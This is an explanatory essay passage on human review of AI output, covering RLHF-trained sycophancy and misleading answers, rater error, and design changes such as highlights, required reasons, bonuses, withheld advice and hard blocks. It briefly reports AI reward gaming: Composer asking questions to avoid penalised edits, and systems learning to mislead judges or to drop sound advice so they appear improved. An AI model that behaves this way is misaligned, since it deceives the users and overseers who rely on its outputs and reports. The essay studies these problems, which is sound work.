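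That experiment is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found problems that made misleading answers much more likely. In one task, the model had to answer questions about a story but usually received too little of it to know the answer. When the researchers fixed this and other problems in one of the experiments, training made the model more accurate. They did not repeat the part with human judges, so their result weakens the evidence but doesn't show that the effect can't happen.

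*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general concern. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of top-rated answers to more than 80%. On one benchmark, RLHF also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including unverified claims.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose that when a user is mistaken, raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In a simple version of the paper's analysis, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get a lower one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. A model that starts out agreeing with 20% of mistakes would agree with 27% at β = 1 and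 66% at β = 5. If the model almost never agreed with mistakes to begin with, training would have little agreement to amplify.

Ordinary quality checks may miss bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected answer before asking for the explanation. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps and often gave reasons for preferring an answer they had not chosen. This suggests that asking people to justify an approval is a poor way to verify it, though it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

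Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices that were closest, the reward model learned almost nothing useful, but reversing the 30% that were clearest did much less damage. The closest choices probably also take raters the most effort to get right.

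Collecting more approvals helps only if the raters' mistakes differ. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that strain shared by raters who work under the same conditions could shift their choices in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove the shift. A hundred tired raters may all approve the same error, and shared mistakes like this also make capture-recapture underestimate the number of errors.

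A system that learns from overrides can also learn the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues imagine 35 of 50 clinicians rejecting a sound recommendation to start a heart drug because they have little experience with it. If the system treats every override as evidence that its advice was wrong, it will learn to stop recommending the drug. The override rate will then fall, making the system appear to have improved, and nobody will be able to accept the recommendation and show that it was right.

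Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, ran into a related problem when it trained its Composer model partly on how users responded to the model's edits. The model began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed because it was also tracking how often the model edited code, and it changed the reward. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that developers track which recommendations a system has stopped making, and occasionally reintroduce some to test on cases with known outcomes.

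## Making disagreement cheaper or acceptance dearer

Once an organisation has estimated how many of its AI's errors get past review, it can try to reduce that number by changing what reviewers give up when they disagree. It can make errors easier to find or fix, make accepting an output more work, pay reviewers to think for themselves, or show them fewer recommendations. It can also make the AI harder to override, which is sensible if most overrides are mistakes.

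Any of these changes can affect undercorrection, overcorrection and review time. The table shows what we would expect if reviewers weigh effort against benefit.

| Change | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight doubtful passages | Falls for highlighted errors, may rise for the rest | Rises if highlights fall on correct text | Falls if people read only the highlights |
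| Make repairs quicker | Falls | Rises | More checking, but quicker repairs |
| Require a reason for every decision | Falls | Could go either way | Rises |
| Pay for independent work | Falls | Rises where the AI is better than the person | Rises |
| Withhold some recommendations | No advice to accept in those cases | No advice to reject in those cases | Depends on how much the advice was helping |
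| Make overriding harder | Rises | Falls | Rises for people who override |

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Fortune (2024) reports that researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on 140 of Accenture's research professionals, who had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources, and blue text below the output listed what it had left out (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). Some participants saw all three colours, some saw only the likely errors and omissions, and some saw no highlights.

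MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that people without highlights missed 31% more errors in one summary and 10% more in the other than people with highlights. The effect on omissions was much larger. *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, an account of the same experiment, reports that people found 17% of omissions without highlights, 54% with the error and omission highlights, and 48% with all three colours. Omissions are normally hard to notice, but the blue text showed readers what was missing.

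Accuracy improved without a significant increase in time, as MIT Sloan Management Review also reports. The researchers call the highlights friction because they interrupt easy reading, but they also make checking easier by showing people where to look. The comparison of errors found and time spent doesn't measure overcorrection, which here would mean deleting true statements because they were highlighted in orange. Fortune describes the tool as hypothetical, so a working tool might highlight the wrong passages more often.

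Highlights had less consistent effects on professional translators. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors, such as altered numbers and reversed meanings, in machine translations that 24 translators edited. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors than those who did not. Two thirds of the translators with highlights edited medical texts more slowly than they later did without highlights, but two thirds edited social media posts faster.

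Translators working into Italian changed more than twice as much text when they had highlights, though some of those changes may have been unnecessary. Those working into Dutch changed about a third less. Only three translators used each version of the software in each language, so individual habits could explain part of the difference between the languages.

Most translators said the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Participants in the Accenture experiment were also no more likely to say that highlights made them more accurate. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of this kind of tool.

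Some translators noticed that the highlights missed errors and went back to checking every sentence. That protects quality but no longer saves time. Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 100 errors without help, and a tool then highlights 62 of the 100. If reviewers read only the highlighted text and catch 80% of the errors in it, they still catch only about 50.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way to estimate a language model's uncertainty about each phrase, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. These methods fail when the model confidently repeats a false claim every time.

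Showing people a model's uncertainty can make them agree with the model more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Some participants saw the model's uncertainty about each word, some about each step of its argument, and some about the whole answer, while a comparison group saw none.

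Word-by-word highlights made people agree with the model more often. Uncertainty scores for each step led them to search the internet less and open fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. One possible reason is that the highlights showed where the model was unsure, which can be quite different from where it was wrong. The researchers did not adjust the scores because current models are often overconfident in their wrong answers.

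### Making repairs quicker

Reviewers have more reason to look for errors if they don't have to repair them. In the 1,000-record example, requiring a written justification raised the cost of a correction to $2.50, and the reviewer stopped checking. Suppose she could instead flag an error with 10 cents' worth of effort and leave the repair and justification to a colleague. The average gain from a check would rise to about 56 cents (0.05 × 0.8 × $13.90). Since a check costs 50 cents, she would check every record. She would flag 40 of the 50 errors, and her colleague would do $100 worth of work to repair and justify them.

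This is a prediction from the model, but the results of the emissions experiment are consistent with it. People caught more errors when they didn't have to type a replacement, though they also changed more correct figures. When a correct output is flagged, the colleague can still clear it before anyone changes it, provided the colleague checks it. Flagging also delays the output, which may matter more for a patient's prescription than for a company's emissions report.

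An interface can also offer replacements that the reviewer selects with a click. Sarti and colleagues suggest combining highlights with proposed edits. But the proposed edits are also AI output and may be wrong. If reviewers accept a replacement for each of 40 errors and 80% of the replacements are right, 8 errors remain, although a log would show 40 corrections.

People are also more willing to use an algorithm when they have a little control over its output. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. More people chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. However, someone who may change a forecast by only 5 points can't fix one that is wrong by 20.

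### Asking for a reason

An organisation can make thoughtless acceptance harder instead of making disagreement easier. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students had up to 20 minutes to write a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

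The main comparison was between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 19% | 14% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
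| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

When students had to give reasons, undercorrection fell by 24 percentage points, and they accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion each, on average. Overcorrection did not rise, and its apparent fall could be due to chance. For most of these students, the extra work took about three minutes, or 22 seconds per suggestion.

That is worthwhile when half of the suggestions are flawed, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that current models produce far fewer flawed ones. If one suggestion in ten were flawed and the requirement worked equally well, people would do about 15 minutes of extra work for each flawed suggestion they avoided.

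Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting did not save them any writing. The employer in the 1,000-record example asked for reasons only for corrections, which made it more attractive to accept errors. An organisation that wants written reasons should ask for them in both cases, or only for acceptances.

Extra clicks alone seem to have had little effect on whether students accepted everything. In a further group of 62 students who could accept everything at once, 32% did so, almost the same share as among students who had to make eight separate decisions. A software error spoiled this group's data on individual choices, but not the data on the initial choice to accept everything.

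Tao and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of the extra time and effort it takes. Being asked for a reason may also hint to students that some suggestions are bad, but a hint alone would probably have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions too. A clearer test would include a group that has to write just as much about something other than the quality of the suggestions.

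Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Of those who rejected the invented theory, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, while only 14 questioned whether it was factually correct. A student who rejects a false theory only because it contradicts their hypothesis may reject a true one for the same reason.

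### Adding a step before the AI's answer

Designers can also add work before people see the AI's answer. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. Some had to click a second button in subjects where they had scored better than the model on a short quiz. This button came with a reminder of both scores.

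People who had to click an extra time to consult the model did so less often, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also consulted it less in biology, where there was no extra click, perhaps because the scores shown as a reminder in other subjects had lowered their opinion of the model in general. Everyone who faced the extra click also saw the scores, so the effect may come more from the reminder than from the click.

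Accuracy should have risen if participants really knew more than the model in the subjects with the extra click. But the quiz was only a rough measure of what they knew, because it had just five questions per subject. Someone who can answer 60% of such questions will get at least four of five right about a third of the time.

A stronger version makes people think before they see any advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested what they call cognitive forcing designs, which included asking people for their own answer first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing it only on request. These reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least.

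Answering first helps because people who have already done the work save no effort by accepting the AI's answer. However, they have to do that work on every case, including the many the AI gets right.

### Paying for independent work

Money can offset the effort instead. Holstein and colleagues calculate that paying people a bonus of λ/P_H for each right answer they work out alone removes the incentive to accept the AI's answers too often. λ is the effort of solving the task, and P_H is the person's chance of being right. For someone who values the effort at 1 penny and is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 1.25 pence, which is more than a penny because they earn it only when they are right.

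One experiment tested larger bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence level. They could either accept the answer or go to another screen and choose from 16 categories. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The static bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The dynamic bonus group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence. Each participant could earn at most £1.80.

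| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on images where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

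Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the static bonus also paid people to pretend to disagree. A participant could choose to solve an image themselves, then select the AI's answer from memory on the next screen. One wrote, of images where they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". The rise in matching answers from 17.3% to 45.4% overstates this gaming, because some people reached the AI's answer honestly, and such matches also become more common when people solve more images themselves.

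The size of the static bonus made this predictable. The same person, who is right 80% of the time and values the effort at a penny, earns 3 pence by accepting the answer of an AI that is never wrong, but an average of 3.8 pence, after subtracting the effort, by solving the image. This person should therefore never accept the AI's answer, however good it is. They would earn even more by copying the AI's answer on the second screen.

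The dynamic bonus avoids much of this problem by paying extra only where the AI is likely to need help. However, its effect on accuracy is less certain than the published tests suggest. The overall gain is 1 percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, well below the 2 or so that researchers usually require to rule out chance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, apparently because their weighted test counts the weights as extra participants. In an ordinary test, even the gain of about 7.5 points on images where people usually beat the AI would not reach that threshold, though the drop in acceptance easily would.

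The dynamic bonus also slowed people down, partly because it made the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 right answers and 8.2 wrong ones per person, compared with 16.3 and 9.1 in the baseline group. An employer might prefer the baseline to get as many right answers as possible in five minutes, or the bonus if they have to deal with the consequences of each wrong one.

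### Giving less advice

McLaughlin and Spiess, who modelled the penalty for overrides that prove wrong, show mathematically that an algorithm can improve decisions by withholding recommendations when it is uncertain. A judge who gets no recommendation has nothing to defer to or override, and so doesn't face the extra penalty.

In one of their examples, a defendant's risk is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one known only to the judge and the other only to the algorithm. Suppose the judge's number is 0.30 and the algorithm's is 0.55, so the risk is 42.5%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge should release anyone whose risk is below 50%. But the algorithm implicitly recommends jail because its number is above 0.5. With the penalty of 1 from the earlier example, the judge releases only people whose risk is below a third, so the judge jails this defendant.

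If the algorithm withholds its number whenever it is close to 0.5, the judge assumes 0.5, estimates the risk at 40% and correctly releases the defendant. But withholding the number can also cause mistakes. If the judge's number were 0.48, the true risk would be 51.5%, but the judge would estimate 49% and release the defendant. That mistake does little harm on average because the two decisions were almost equally good. Withholding a number of 0.95 would be much worse because the judge would lose valuable information.

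The method also depends on how people interpret the lack of a recommendation. If judges learn that the algorithm tends to make no recommendation about dangerous defendants, the lack of one amounts to a recommendation to jail.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose withholding advice for a different reason, which is that disagreements take up experts' time. In their setting, an expert makes a decision first, and the AI then chooses whether to comment. For a yes-or-no decision in which both mistakes are equally bad, their rule is to disagree with the expert only if

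a × (2q − 1) > α

Here a is the chance that the expert accepts the AI's advice, and q is the chance that the AI is right. Accepting the advice removes an error with probability q and creates one with probability 1 − q, so the average gain is the difference, 2q − 1. The effort of resolving the disagreement is α (alpha), measured as a fraction of the harm from one wrong decision.

Suppose the burden on a doctor of disagreeing with the AI once is a tenth as bad as the harm from one wrong decision, so α is 0.1. If the AI is 80% likely to be right and the doctor accepts half of its advice, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the AI should give its advice. If the doctor accepts only a tenth of its advice, the gain is 0.06 and the AI should withhold it.

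Wolczynski and colleagues tested the approach on simulated experts in three areas, including heart disease. In one simulation, the experts were right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI was right 78% of the time. When the ordinary AI advised on every case, it made the final decisions worse, even when disagreements took no effort to resolve. The selective system avoided this loss.

But the rule can withhold advice from the people who most need it. An overconfident doctor who rejects everything would get no advice, and patients would suffer from the doctor's mistakes. An organisation should try to find out why the doctor rejects good advice before it accepts the system's silence as efficient. The simulations also can't show how real doctors would react to a system that gives advice only occasionally.

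### Making the AI hard to override

So far, the aim has been to stop people from accepting too much, but people sometimes override a system too often, and making this harder can prevent serious harm. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. The software used a fixed rule rather than AI, but the trial shows what can happen when an organisation makes disagreement difficult.

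Some clinicians kept prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. A trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two systems. In the usual system, a pharmacist phoned to warn about the combination. In the new one, the computer blocked the order, and to override it a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia.

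After 57% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the designers wanted. In the comparison group, the same was true for 13.5% of the orders that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others got warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no specific harm from these delays in the patients' records, but the ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to leave the comparison group without the alert.

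The higher response rate means about 85 more desired responses among the 194 alerts, compared with four delays. But those alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one patient in thirteen had a delay. Not reordering a drug is also only a stand-in for preventing a bleed. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

Strom told HCPLive that such alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable case was a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. A hard block makes sense when the system is almost never wrong, a mistaken override would be very harmful, and legitimate exceptions can get through quickly. Most AI recommendations don't meet these conditions. If a system is wrong in one case in twenty, making its advice hard to override also makes those errors hard to override.

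### Choosing which change to make

To compare these changes, an organisation can subtract the harm from spoiled outputs and the cost of extra time from the value of the additional errors caught:

Gain per output = p × u × H − (1 − p) × o × S − t × w

In this formula, p is the AI's error rate, u is the fall in the undercorrection rate, and o is the rise in the overcorrection rate. H is the harm from an uncorrected error, S is the harm from wrongly changing a correct output, t is the extra time per output, and w is the cost of that time.

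Suppose an employer is considering whether to require a reason for every decision on 1,000 records, 50 of which are wrong. Each error left in the finished records costs $200, whether the AI or the reviewer made it. For illustration, assume that the requirement has the same effect as it did on the students, reducing undercorrection by 24 points and adding 22 seconds of work per record, paid at $30 an hour. Assume also that it raises overcorrection by 1 point.

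| | All 1,000 records | The 100 records the AI is least sure about |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 50 | 25 |
| Additional errors caught | 12, worth $2,400 | 6, worth $1,200 |
| Right records spoiled | 9.5, costing $1,900 | 0.75, costing $150 |
| Extra time | 6.1 hours, costing $183 | 37 minutes, costing $18 |
| Net gain | $317 | $1,032 |

Asking for reasons on every record is barely worthwhile, mainly because of the spoiled records and much less because of the time it takes. If the AI's error rate fell to 2% and everything else stayed the same, the requirement would leave the employer about $1,180 worse off, so a rule that is worthwhile with one model can lose money with a more accurate one.

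Limiting the requirement to the 100 records the AI is least confident about catches half as many additional errors but more than triples the net gain. This assumes that those records contain half of the AI's errors, an assumption the employer would have to check with an audit. If the AI is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, choosing records by confidence has no advantage.

The calculation is very sensitive to overcorrection. If asking for reasons on all the records raised overcorrection by 2 points instead of 1, the $317 gain would become a loss of $1,583. A trial needs about 3,800 correct outputs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. Tao and colleagues had about 260 decisions on correct suggestions per group. Their trial was large enough to show a large fall in undercorrection, but one that size could easily miss a rise in overcorrection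 big enough to cancel the benefit.
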